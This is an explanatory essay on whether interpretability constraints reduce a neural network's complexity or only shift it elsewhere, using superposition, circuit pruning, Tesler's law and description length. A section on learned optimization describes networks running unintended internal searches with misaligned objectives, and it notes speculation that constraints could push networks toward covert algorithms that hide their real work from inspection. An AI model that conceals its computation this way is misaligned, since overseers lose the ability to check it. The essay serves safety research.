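# Whether interpretability constraints remove a neural network's complexity or move it elsewhere

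## Background: how networks store what they learn, and the constraints meant to make it readable

Engineers choose a neural network's overall shape, or architecture, and a training procedure then adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside it, called weights, until it performs a task well. The trained network usually works, but usually nobody can explain how. Interpretability researchers try to work out what such a network computes between input and output. Much of this work explains networks after training, but some researchers instead restrict the architecture, weights or training objective so that people can follow the computation more easily. Such a restriction is called an interpretability constraint, and a network trained under one from the start is called interpretable by design. Researchers disagree about what these constraints do to a network's complexity.

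### Weights, activations and training loss

A neural network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. The network receives its input as a list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer uses its weights to compute many weighted sums of the numbers it receives, then applies a simple fixed function to each sum. (A common choice, the ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones alone.) Each sum belongs to one neuron, and the neuron's value on a given input is its activation. After training, the weights stay fixed, but the activations change with the input. Training lowers the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the outputs are on a large set of examples. For a language model, which predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. Training repeatedly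 calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it.

Nothing in this procedure rewards a layout that people can read. Ordinary models are dense, meaning that almost all their weights are nonzero. In a dense model, each neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, and most neurons seem to perform many distinct functions, according to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025).

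Many settings of the weights can fit the same examples equally well. The inductive bias of training is whatever makes it prefer one of these settings. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) point out in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that a bias towards simple solutions can be explicit or implicit. Engineers can impose one explicitly, for instance by penalising certain weights or allowing few connections, but networks also tend to fit simple functions even without such constraints.

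### Features and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as "inside a quotation", though this definition is loose. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) considers three working definitions, is written with one of them in mind, and warns against settling on any of them too early. It describes each feature as a direction in the space of activations. In a layer with two neurons, that space is a plane, and every pair of activations is a point on it. A feature is an arrow from the origin, and the more strongly the feature is present, the further the point moves in the arrow's direction. When several features are present, their arrows add up.

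Two neurons can represent two features as arrows along the two axes, so that each neuron stands for one feature. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three features, the colours red, green and blue. Red gets the arrow (1, 0), green gets (−1/2, √3/2) and blue gets (−1/2, −√3/2), so the arrows have equal length and sit 120 degrees apart. A later layer can read how much red is present by measuring how far the activation point reaches along the red arrow, then applying a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Pure red gives 1 for red and −1/2 for each of the others, so after the ReLU the readings are exact.

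With more than one colour present, the scheme begins to fail. Working the arithmetic through for a few inputs gives:

| Input (red, green, blue) | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Colours read back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | (1, 0, 0) |
| Red and green (1, 1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.87 | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| White (1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |
| Dark red (1/3, 0, 0) | 0.33 | 0 | (0.33, 0, 0) |
| Salmon (1, 2/3, 2/3) | 0.33 | 0 | (0.33, 0, 0) |

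When red and green are both present, each is read back at half strength, because their arrows point partly away from each other. White cancels out completely, so it is stored the same way as black. Dark red and salmon land on the same point, so no later layer can distinguish them. This cross-talk between features is called interference. Superposition means giving features overlapping directions so that a layer can store more of them than it has neurons.

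The losses are tolerable if the colours rarely appear together. Ivanitskiy and colleagues note that when at most two of the three colours are present, each point on the plane has only one possible reading. The half-strength readings in the second row are then a flaw of the crude readout, since the point still identifies the colour. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general conditions. Only a few features should be active on any one input, so that most collisions never happen, and the network has to work despite the rest.

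Larger layers can store many more features. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that when features are either on or off and their directions are well spread, a ReLU readout can identify exactly which features are active, as long as the number of active features stays below a limit on the order of √d, where d is the number of neurons. The total number of features can be much larger than d. If the active features are chosen at random, the limit is higher, though the readout may then fail on a few combinations.

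Networks learn such arrangements during training, without anyone designing them. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to compress five features into two neurons and then reconstruct them. When all the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. As the features became rarer, it began to store the extra ones too. With five equally important features, each present 5 per cent of the time, their directions formed a regular pentagon. A version without the ReLU kept only as many features as it had neurons. These were toy models trained on made-up data, and the researchers thought it very unclear how far the results carry over to real networks. They still hypothesised that an ordinary network is in some sense a noisy simulation of a much bigger network with sparse connections.

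The colour example also shows why superposition makes single neurons hard to read. The activation of neuron 1 is the amount of red minus half the green minus half the blue, so a value of 0.33 could mean a dark red, a salmon or some other colour. Neurons in language models look even harder to read. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

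This interference also affects the weights. A later neuron that needs only red reads along the red arrow, but it also picks up −1/2 of any green or blue present. In effect, it has connections to green and blue that serve no purpose. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, came to regard such weights as a central obstacle to getting from an explanation of a model's output on one example to an explanation of the model in general. In a dense model, a single weight can also take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each (*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, 2026).

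### Circuits, ablation and pruning

A circuit is the part of a network that can still produce one behaviour when the rest is switched off. To find one, a researcher defines a narrow behaviour, chooses a way to switch parts off, and searches for the smallest part that still produces that behaviour.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) studied transformers, the architecture behind current language models, using 20 small tasks they wrote in the programming language Python. Each task is a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. In one, a string opens with a single or double quotation mark, and the model has to close it with the same kind. A transformer keeps a running list of numbers for each token, and every layer reads from that list and adds to it. Components called attention heads carry information from one token's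 list to another's. The researchers treated each neuron, and each similarly small place where a component reads, writes or compares numbers, as a node, and each nonzero weight between two nodes as an edge.

Ablation means switching off a node. Gao and colleagues did this by freezing each deleted node at its average activation over the training data, which removes the node's information about the particular input but keeps its usual level. Setting the activation to zero could break computations unrelated to the task, because later layers may depend on a constant value that the node carries regardless of the input.

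Pruning means searching for nodes to delete. Trying every subset is infeasible, so the researchers gave each node an adjustable on/off switch. They held the network's weights fixed and trained the switches to keep both the task loss and the number of surviving nodes low, stopping at a fixed target loss. They then ablated only the surviving nodes, which form the circuit, left everything else running, and checked that performance on the task collapsed. A circuit is sufficient and necessary for the task if it reaches the target loss on its own and performance collapses without it.

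The surviving circuit for the quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It works in two steps, and a reader can check every part of both against the weights. In the first layer, one neuron becomes positive on either kind of opening mark, and a second becomes positive on a double mark and negative on a single one. Much later, at the point where the string should close, an attention head uses the first neuron to locate the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value, which determines which mark comes next.

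The size of a circuit still depends on choices made in measuring it. A stricter target loss gives a larger circuit. The method of ablation matters too, because replacing a node's activation with its average can give it a value it never takes in practice, and removes variation that the behaviour might depend on. A harsher test replaces each supposedly irrelevant node's activation with values it takes on other inputs, and Gao and colleagues found in early experiments that their circuits had much more trouble passing it. They describe their circuits as a clear improvement on earlier work, but still not fully faithful to the model.

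### The main kinds of constraint

Some constraints aim for sparse activations, so that only a few neurons respond to any one input. Softmax linear units, an activation function from 2022, are an example. Others aim for sparse weights. Gao and colleagues trained weight-sparse transformers by keeping only the largest weights in each layer and resetting the rest to zero after every training step. A concept bottleneck forces the network to first predict human-named concepts, such as "bone spur" or "wing colour", and then compute its answer from those predictions alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) applied this method to knee x-rays and bird photographs. A last kind of constraint restricts the network to readable, program-like operations. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) trained transformers this way, and the circuits they learned resemble code in a small programming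 language called RASP.

The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) instead sorts the field into five families, including one for networks that split their work among separate modules.

Most of these constraints rule out some solutions and change the inductive bias among those that remain. Neither effect guarantees that the trained network will be readable, and sparse activations are the best-studied example of a constraint that fell short. Bricken and colleagues increased activation sparsity until only one neuron could be active at a time, which removes superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. To explain why, they consider a single neuron that either fires or stays silent, and four equally common features, A to D, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly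 a quarter of the time and otherwise has to guess among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favours the polysemantic neuron. Bricken and colleagues concluded that changes of architecture could not produce a language model made entirely of single-meaning neurons, and turned to analysing trained models instead.

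### Learned optimization

People who worry about learned optimization, or mesa-optimization, have a particular stake in this. Hubinger and colleagues, who introduced the term "mesa-optimization", call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Training is an optimizer in this sense, since it searches through settings of the weights. Learned optimization occurs when the network that training produces is also an optimizer.

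"Risks from Learned Optimization" describes two dangers. A network might run a powerful search that its programmers never intended, and the objective of that search might differ from the one used in training. The paper's example of the second is an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent that has learned to seek red things scores just as well in those mazes, but in a maze with blue doors and other red objects, it would go to the red objects instead of the doors.

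Whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs, so behaviour alone cannot show it. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it does no searching, because its designer already did that. Hubinger and colleagues noted that it would be hard to check whether a network is an optimizer, partly because networks are so difficult to interpret and partly because "optimizer" has no precise general definition. They chose to argue from theory rather than concrete examples that the possibility of a network being an optimizer should be taken seriously.

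A network that people could read would make the check much easier, but only if they can read the part that matters. In a concept bottleneck model, people can inspect the named concepts, but an ordinary deep network extracts those concepts from the pixels. Some later versions, described in the survey by Gao and colleagues, add a side channel through which information reaches the answer without passing through the named concepts. If a constraint only moves complexity out of the readable part, a learned search could be in the rest of the network, and inspecting the readable part might falsely reassure people.

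The question is therefore whether an interpretability constraint can reduce the total complexity of what a network computes without lowering performance or making something else worse, or whether it can only move that complexity elsewhere. If a constraint does lead training to a simpler solution, a second question is whether that solution is more or less likely to contain a learned search.

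## The claim that complexity is conserved

The view that a constraint can only move complexity around comes from software design. Around 1984 Larry Tesler, a computer scientist who worked on graphical interfaces at Xerox PARC and Apple, formulated a law of conservation of complexity. His web page *The Law of Conservation of Complexity* gives the original wording: "Every application has an inherent amount of irreducible complexity." Tesler thought the only question was whether the user, the application developer or the platform developer would have to deal with it.

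### Tesler's law

*Laws of UX*, a design handbook by Jon Yablonski, illustrates the law with email. Every message needs a sender and a recipient. A modern email program fills in the sender and suggests recipients as the user types. The user does less because programmers did extra work to build these features.

Tesler used the law to persuade Apple's managers and outside software companies to adopt common standards. If a million users each waste a minute a day on something that an engineer could have fixed in a week, he argued, the company is penalising the users to make the engineer's job easier. Fixing it would add a little complexity to the engineer's work and save the users about 16,700 hours a day, roughly eight years of one person's full-time work. Tesler's own case for moving complexity was therefore that moving it removes most of the trouble it causes, which is odd for a conservation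 law.

Tesler's page also collects other people's versions of the law, which make different claims. Eachan Fletcher wrote in 2008 that a system needs some minimum of complexity to achieve its goals, and that people can move this minimum but never reduce it. The same year, Dino Esposito and Andrea Saltarello wrote in a book on software architecture that total complexity is always constant. The interface designer Bruce Tognazzini likewise wrote in *The Complexity Paradox* (1998) that nobody can reduce the complexity of a task, only shift the burden.

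The total complexity of a program that does a given job is not constant. If you add a thousand lines that never run to a working program and then delete them, its complexity rises and falls while it does the same job. The job may still have a minimum complexity, because this example doesn't show that the original program could be shorter. In another example from *Laws of UX*, online shops let customers reuse their billing address as the shipping address, and Yablonski describes the complexity as shifting to the developers. But the second copy of the address contained no new information, so the customer's extra typing was never part of the minimum, and the shop removed it by writing a little code once.

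### Essential and accidental complexity

The computer scientist Frederick Brooks allowed for both a minimum level of complexity in a program and complexity above that minimum. His *No Silver Bullet* (1986) sorted the difficulties of programming into essential and accidental ones. Essential difficulties belong to the problem itself: the data, the relationships among them, and the rules the program has to follow. Accidental difficulties come from the tools programmers use. Early programmers had to manage the machine's registers and branches as well as the problem they were trying to solve. High-level languages let them write in terms of operations and data types instead, and most observers, according to Brooks, credited these languages with at least a fivefold gain in productivity. He described the complexity they eliminated as "never inherent in the program at all".

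Tesler could have replied that the registers had not gone away. A compiler, the program that translates a high-level language into machine instructions, now handles them, and a team had to write it. This counts as removing complexity if one looks at a single program, and as moving it if one looks at the whole system. The team wrote the compiler once, which saved every later programmer the work of managing registers.

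Brooks also worked out the limit on the possible gain. If a fraction *a* of the work is accidental, eliminating all of it speeds the work up by a factor of 1/(1 − *a*). If half the work is accidental, the speed can at most double. A tenfold gain would require nine-tenths of the work to be accidental, and Brooks believed that the conceptual part already took most of the time. Likewise, a constraint that removes only accidental complexity from a neural network can shrink the total by at most a factor of 1/(1 − *a*), so the dispute depends on how much of an ordinary trained network's complexity is accidental.

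The programmer Dan Luu thinks nobody can estimate that share, at least for software. *Against essential and accidental complexity* (2020) argues that an estimate would require foreseeing every future tool, along with the problems that people don't yet attempt because current tools make them hopeless. Luu had recently queried on the order of 100 petabytes of data at work to study how his company's software used its machines. Each query used about a year of processor time and finished in minutes. By his calculation, a single query would have taken about ten Cray-2 supercomputers in 1986, and according to one source he found, 27 were ever built. Nobody in 1986 could have counted this difficulty as accidental, since nobody would have considered the job. Luu thought that essential complexity was at most 1 per cent of the complexity he had to deal with.

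He also denied that essential and accidental complexity are sharply distinct. Brooks treated buying ready-made software as a way to attack the essential kind and better languages as a way to attack the accidental kind. But text-search functions can come in a separate library or as part of the language, and they save the programmer the same effort either way.

Luu's examples show that a programmer's share of the work has shrunk enormously, but they are weaker evidence that the complexity itself has shrunk. He credited one plotting library with at least halving his time on plotting, but the library's developers had to deal with a lot of complexity to make this possible. He also noted that the library exists only because computers have become so fast. Much of the complexity he counted as accidental has moved to other people and to hardware, as Tesler would have predicted. Luu's point about estimates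 still holds, because failing to find a simpler solution with today's methods is weak evidence that there isn't one.

### The version for neural networks

*Interpretability isn't Free* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a related claim about language models. It responds to work on softmax linear units, an activation function whose designers suspected that it had made some features readable by hiding others. It argues that if a network has learned to store more concepts than it has neurons, which is called superposition, the extra concepts must be lowering its loss. A network of the same shape with only one concept per neuron would have to drop some of them. Training also strongly pushes the network to make full use of every neuron, so we should not expect much spare capacity.

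The conclusion applies only if the model's size and architecture stay the same, in which case the author expects interpretability to reduce performance. A larger network might keep its performance, but somebody would have to untangle the overlapping concepts and give each its own neuron. That would make the model larger, "potentially exponentially", because each combination of active neurons could encode a different concept. Twenty neurons that are either on or off have 2²⁰ combinations, so in the worst case a layer of twenty neurons would become a layer of about a million. The author did not know of any method for untangling the concepts, and thought that simply adding neurons to an ordinary model would not help, because training would fill them with finer concepts that each reduce the loss slightly.

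The author was not confident in any of this, had not formalised it, and had no exact definition of "the same architecture". A model with a different activation function still counted as the same. The proviso does not settle whether a network has changed size if it has many more neurons but sets most of its weights to zero, since it may have fewer nonzero weights. The post also ties interpretability closely to having one concept per neuron, which is only one aim of interpretability constraints.

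So the post predicts worse performance or a larger network, but does not claim that total complexity stays constant. It also quotes a comment by the writer Gwern Branwen that comes closer to claiming that complexity moves elsewhere. Branwen asked whether interpretability methods might push networks towards covert algorithms, which look simple on the surface but do their real work out of sight. He compared this to CycleGAN, a system that translates pictures from one style into another and back, and that can learn to hide information about the original picture in the translated one. He gave no example of a language model doing the same.

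In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott are pessimistic because current models are so large. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while researchers would ideally like an explanation short enough to fit in a person's short-term memory. Hendrycks and Hiscott think it unlikely that anyone could distil the model's behaviour into a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, which would mean compressing it by a factor of more than a billion. If that were possible, they add, the model itself could probably be made far simpler and orders of magnitude more efficient. They quote the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved ages ago.

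They also warn about what short explanations leave out. In their view, much of a model's complexity exists to handle cases where no simple rule gives the right answer, and risks often arise in those cases. Brooks made a similar point about software in 1986. He argued that physicists could make progress with simplified models because the details they ignored were not essential to the phenomena, but that describing a program without its complexity often leaves out its essence.

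Hendrycks and Hiscott are criticising attempts to explain ordinary models after training, but their reasoning seems to count against constraints too. They argue that if a short explanation existed, the model could be much simpler. This is an objection only for someone who already doubts that the model could be much simpler, and people who build networks to be interpretable by design hope it could. Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves mention that models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers. They take this to mean that a model's organisation matters more than its individual parts, but it could also mean that trained models contain a good deal they do not need.

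Their argument works better as a point about human memory. Suppose a one-terabyte model had an equally good one-gigabyte alternative. A constraint that led training to the smaller model would remove 99.9 per cent of the file, but what remained would still be about a million times longer than a paragraph. People could study it only piece by piece, as engineers do with a large program. A model can therefore be far above its complexity floor and still be far too big for anyone to hold in mind.

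### The argument as premises

None of these writers sets out the full argument that constraints can only relocate complexity. Put together from their claims, it runs:

1. A task at a given level of performance has a complexity floor. In some stated measure, no solution can be simpler than this.
2. Ordinary training produces a network close to that floor.
3. The constrained network performs as well as the ordinary one.
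4. So any complexity that has disappeared from the part people look at has gone somewhere else.

The existence of a floor is the least controversial part. If complexity means the length of a program in bits, then among all the programs that do the task well enough, at least one must be the shortest. But this is only a minimum. Call the floor *F*, and split the constrained network's complexity into a readable part *R* and everything else, *H*. If the network performs as well as before, the floor guarantees that

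*R* + *H* ≥ *F*.

The minimum complexity needed for a given performance, or floor, doesn't determine how far above it the ordinary network is. Suppose the ordinary network measures 100 units and the readable part of the constrained network measures 30. If the floor is 95, the rest of the constrained network must measure at least 65, so the constraint can have removed at most 5 units. If the floor is 40, the rest need only measure 10, so the constraint may have removed as many as 60. The conservation claim therefore depends on the premise that ordinary training comes close to the floor.

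The post supports that premise by citing the pressure that training puts on every neuron. This pressure is real, but it pushes the network to lower its loss. Unless engineers add a penalty, a network of fixed size can use the neurons it already has to do something in a roundabout way without raising the loss. Every neuron can therefore be in use even if the network as a whole is inefficient. A reader's comment beneath the post suggests that an interpretability constraint might even help by getting training out of a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves even though a better one exists elsewhere.

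The premise also depends on what one counts. Superposition lets a network use fewer neurons, but the interference it causes adds connections that serve no purpose. The same network could therefore be near the floor in neurons and well above it in connections. Anyone who argues from the floor has to name one measure and use it throughout. If a constraint lowers the number of connections and raises the number of neurons, there is no fixed way to convert one into the other and show that the changes cancel out.

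Performance must also be matched carefully, because the floor on complexity depends on the level of performance. Tognazzini thought that when software makes a task simpler, people start attempting harder ones. Training may similarly use the room that a constraint frees up to learn finer concepts, so a comparison at different losses would mix the effect of the constraint with the effect of those added concepts. Matching the average loss can also mislead, because the constrained network may do slightly better on common cases and much worse on rare ones. In that case, some of the missing complexity has not moved elsewhere, because the network has stopped doing the part of the task that needed it, which is the danger that Hendrycks and Hiscott see in simple explanations.

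Complexity also differs from readability. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) suggested that many architectures might perform about equally well but differ greatly in how easily people can reverse-engineer them. Two equally complex networks could then differ a lot in readability, much as two programs of the same length can. So if a constraint makes a network easier to follow, that alone does not show that any complexity has left the part people are looking at.

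### Four possible outcomes

When a constraint does make the readable part simpler, four things may have happened.

An interpretability constraint removes complexity if the total complexity falls, performance stays the same, and nothing else gets worse in exchange. For example, an ordinary network might detect an opening quotation mark separately in three places, while the constrained one detects it once and reuses the result. Programmers do the same when they merge similar pieces of code into one subroutine.

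When complexity moves elsewhere inside the model, the readable part gets simpler while the rest takes over its computation. This can happen in a concept bottleneck model with a side channel.

Moving complexity outside the model requires a larger network, more compute or more labour. A concept bottleneck for knee x-rays, for example, needs people to label training images for concepts such as bone spurs as well as for the final diagnosis. Another example is a network that needs several times as many neurons to reach the same loss.

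The last possibility is that the network is simpler because it does the task less well. Models with softmax linear units but no extra normalisation step performed only as well as ordinary models 30 to 50 per cent smaller.

| Outcome | Performance | Readable part | Rest of the network | Size, compute and labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Same | Simpler | No more complex | No higher |
| Relocation inside the model | Same | Simpler | More complex | No higher |
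| Relocation outside the model | Same | Simpler | No more complex | Higher |
| Lost performance | Worse | Simpler | Varies | Varies |

Real cases can combine these outcomes, and which one appears can depend on what the experimenter keeps fixed. A model that performs like one 30 to 50 per cent smaller would have to be about 1.4 to 2 times as large to make up the difference, if the same ratio held at the larger size. The ratio might well be worse, since Elhage and colleagues found that the performance loss was greater in larger models. This looks like lost performance if size is fixed and like complexity moved into size if performance is fixed. The 2022 post describes the same choice when it predicts either worse performance or a larger model.

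To tell whether a constraint removes complexity or moves it, a researcher has to compare the constrained network with an ordinary one on the same data, checking rare cases separately from the average. The complexity measure has to cover the whole network, not just a small circuit. If performance holds up when the researcher switches off the readable part, another part of the network is doing the task. The researcher also has to count neurons, nonzero weights, the compute for training and running the network, and any labels that people supplied. The comparison should also include pruning the ordinary network after training, because if that simplifies it just as much, the simplification isn't specific to the constraint.

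Suppose a constraint cuts a network's complexity to a tenth and adds 5 per cent to its running costs. Under the strict definition, this is relocation outside the model, because another cost has risen. But it would be a very poor example of conservation, because the added cost is so small compared with the complexity removed. Similarly, Tesler's engineer does not take on a million minutes of work a day.

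Researchers can make these comparisons without knowing where the floor is. One constrained network that performs as well as the ordinary network, with a lower total on some measure and no increase elsewhere, would prove that the ordinary network was above the floor on that measure. Failing to find such a network would prove much less. If ten constraints in a row reduce performance, the floor may be close, or researchers may not yet have found a constraint that works.

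## Description length and the shortest possible solution

An argument that relies on a task having a minimum complexity must use one measure of complexity throughout. The most general candidate is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that performs the task. Every task has a minimum by this measure, but nobody can calculate it, so experiments are needed to investigate how far an ordinary network exceeds it.

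### The shortest program

Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, illustrates the idea with three sequences of 10,000 bits. The first is 0001 repeated 2,500 times, which a single line of code can print. The second records the tosses of a fair coin, and the shortest program that prints it almost certainly contains the whole sequence. The third has about four 0s for every 1 and no other pattern, and a good code can use this imbalance to compress the sequence to roughly 7,200 bits.

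The Kolmogorov complexity of a sequence *x*, written *K*(*x*), is the length of the shortest program that prints *x* and then stops. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at this idea independently in the 1960s. Similarly, the Kolmogorov complexity of a function *f*, written *K*(*f*), is the length of the shortest program that computes *f*. A trained network computes a function from inputs to outputs, so it has a Kolmogorov complexity too.

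The length of the shortest program for *x* can depend on the programming language, but the invariance theorem limits how much. A program in any general-purpose language can include an interpreter that runs programs written in another. So the shortest Python program for *x* is never longer than the shortest C program for *x* plus a C interpreter written in Python, and the same holds with the languages swapped. The two lengths therefore differ by at most a constant that depends on the two languages but not on *x*.

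If *x* needs billions of bits, an interpreter of a few million bits makes little difference. For small objects, the constant can be larger than the complexity being measured, and Grünwald warns that the invariance theorem is then of little use. A programmer could even design a language in which a chosen network has a program one character long.

A worse problem is that no program can calculate *K*(*x*) for every *x*. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) introduces the proof with Berry's paradox, about "the smallest number that cannot be described by twenty syllables or less". The phrase describes that number in nineteen syllables, which is a contradiction. The same argument applies to programs. Suppose a million-bit program could calculate *K* for any sequence. With a few extra lines, it could go through all sequences in order of length and print the first one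 whose complexity is at least a billion bits. The extended program would be barely longer than a million bits, yet it would print a sequence that no program under a billion bits can print. So the original program cannot exist.

You can't compute *K*(*x*) by running every possible program, shortest first, until one prints *x*, because some programs never stop and no general method can tell which. Running them all in parallel gives an estimate of *K*(*x*) that can only decrease, but you can't know in general whether it has reached the true value.

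Chaitin proved that any fixed system of sound axioms has a limit above which it cannot prove that any particular sequence's complexity lies. The limit also applies to predicting a particular dataset. A program that prints the dataset predicts it perfectly, so a proof that any predictor must be long would also prove that the dataset has high complexity.

The argument that constraints only relocate complexity holds only if ordinary training ends near the shortest possible solution. When complexity is measured by program length, nobody could ever prove this for a large network, because they would have to prove that no much shorter program exists. Restricting the allowed programs, say to networks of one fixed shape, makes the minimum calculable in principle, but there are far too many candidates to check in practice.

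Kolmogorov complexity also belongs to the function and not to the network. Two networks that give the same output on every input have the same *K*(*f*), however tangled one of them is. If a constraint changed only how a network computes its function, *K*(*f*) would stay exactly where it was, and someone could call that conservation. It would be an empty victory, because people who build networks to be interpretable by design care about how the network is laid out. So it helps to separate the floor *F* for the task, the complexity of the function that training happened to find, and the length of the network as it is actually written down:

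*F* ≤ *K*(*f*) ≤ length of the network as written + *c*.

The constant *c* is the length of a program that runs networks. A network's description can be longer than the minimum because the network computes a simple function in a long-winded way, or because the function includes things the task does not need, such as memorised noise. A constraint might remove either kind of excess.

### Paying for the model and for its mistakes

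A floor also needs a level of performance. The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, handles performance and complexity in one currency. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, explain it with a sender, Alice, and a receiver, Bob. Both have the same inputs, and Alice wants to send Bob the correct outputs in as few bits as possible. She can send a model first and then send the outputs in a code based on the model's predictions. This is a two-part code, and its total length is

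|*H*| + |*D*:*H*|.

*H* is the hypothesis (the model), and |*H*| is the number of bits Alice needs to describe it. *D* is the data, and |*D*:*H*| is the number of bits she needs to describe the data once Bob has the model.

The second term, |*D*:*H*|, is shorter when the model predicts the data better. Bédard gives the example of eight horses that race repeatedly, with chances of winning of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and, for each of the other four, 1/64. Naming the winner with a fixed-length code takes 3 bits a race. If the favourite gets the codeword 0, the next horse 10, the next 110 and so on, with six-bit codewords for the four outsiders, the average drops to 2 bits. In general, encoding an outcome takes −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability the model gave it. This is a language model's training loss, apart from a change of units, so |*D*:*H*| is the average loss per token multiplied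 by the number of tokens. Ordinary training optimises this term and ignores |*H*|.

Minimising the sum does not always favour the smallest model. Suppose one model takes 8 million bits to describe, and another takes 10 million but predicts each token slightly better, saving 0.01 bits per token. On 100 million tokens, the better predictions save 1 million bits, which is less than the 2 million extra bits needed to describe the larger model. Alice sends the model only once, but the savings grow with the data, so the two totals are equal at 200 million tokens. On a billion tokens, the larger model's total is 8 million bits shorter.

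The objective discourages overfitting for the same reason. Grünwald illustrates this by fitting curves to points on a graph. A straight line has a short description but misses the pattern. A polynomial of degree *n* − 1 can pass through all *n* points, but it needs *n* coefficients and mostly describes the noise. A third-degree polynomial with a few small errors gives the shortest total description.

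In these terms, comparing two networks at matched performance means comparing |*H*| when |*D*:*H*| is the same for both, preferably on data that neither saw in training.

|*H*| is hard to measure because it depends on the choice of code for the model. There is only one sensible code for the data given a model, but Grünwald points out that the same hypothesis can be very long under one model code and short under another. Shaw and colleagues therefore require a universal code, in which every computable function has some version no longer than its Kolmogorov complexity plus a constant. The smallest total length then differs between any two universal codes by at most a constant, just as the length of the shortest program does between two programming languages.

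A family of codes for transformers provably approaches the shortest possible description as the networks grow. In this construction, the weights act as an interpreter, and a string of learned tokens in front of the input holds a program. If the program has |*z*| bits, the network can be described in about |*z*| bits plus a small logarithmic term by storing the weights coarsely, fitting the number of program tokens to the program and reusing the same weights in every layer. Without those three measures, the description of the same network grows with its total number of parameters, so the measured length depends heavily on whether the code exploits repetition.

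### Few weights and short descriptions

Weight sparsity is the simplest case where counting parts and counting bits give different results. A dense model with 1,000,000 weights, each stored in 8 bits, takes 8 million bits to write out in a fixed order.

A sparse model might also have 1,000,000 nonzero weights at 8 bits each, but spread over 100 million possible positions. The values again take 8 million bits, but the description must also include the positions of the nonzero weights, a pattern researchers call the mask. The obvious way to encode the mask is one yes-or-no bit per position, which takes 100 million bits. Giving each nonzero weight its own address takes log₂ 100,000,000, or about 26.6 bits, per weight, for a total of about 26.6 million bits. This is still wasteful because it also records the order of the addresses, which is irrelevant to the mask.

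The cheapest code that treats all masks alike puts every possible mask in a numbered list and sends the number. If there are *N* positions and *k* nonzero weights, the list has "*N* choose *k*" entries, and the number takes the base-2 logarithm of that many bits. With 8 positions and 3 nonzero weights there are 56 masks, so 6 bits are enough. For large numbers a good approximation is

mask cost ≈ *k* · log₂(*eN*/*k*),

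where *e* is about 2.718. With *N* at 100 million and *k* at 1 million, *eN*/*k* is about 272 and its logarithm is about 8.1. Each nonzero weight needs about 8.1 bits for its position on top of 8 bits for its value, and the sparse model comes out at twice the length of the dense one.

| Model | Nonzero weights | Bits for values | Bits for positions | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1,000,000 | 8.0 million | none | 8.0 million |
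| Sparse, 100 million positions | 1,000,000 | 8.0 million | 8.1 million | 16.1 million |
| Sparse, 100 million positions | 465,000 | 3.7 million | 4.3 million | 8.0 million |
| Sparse, 100 million positions | 100,000 | 0.8 million | 1.1 million | 1.9 million |

The sparse and dense models have equally long descriptions when the sparse one has about 465,000 nonzero weights. If the sparse model needs more than that to match the dense model's predictions, its description is longer even though it has fewer nonzero weights. Recording the position of each nonzero weight takes more bits as these weights get rarer, about 9.2 bits each at 465,000, so halving their number does not quite halve the description.

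Gao and colleagues note in a footnote to their work on weight-sparse transformers that describing which weights are nonzero takes on the order of *L*₀ · log *N* bits, where *L*₀ is the number of nonzero weights and *N* the total number of parameters. They use this to explain why a larger model with the same number of nonzero weights can do more, since there are more places to put them. Making *N* ten times larger adds about 3.3 bits per nonzero weight, so a network with a million nonzero weights gains about 3.3 million bits of possible description with no change in *L*₀. In their sparsest models about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so specifying the position of each takes about 11.4 bits.

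The figures in the table come from one encoding, so they are upper limits on description length. If the mask follows a rule, for instance that every neuron connects only to its ten nearest neighbours, a short program can generate it and the positions take almost no bits to describe. The values may also compress, in both the dense and the sparse model. Reordering the neurons in a layer changes the mask but not the function, so some of the mask's bits are unnecessary. For a layer of 10,000 neurons, this is about 118,000 bits, too few to change the comparison.

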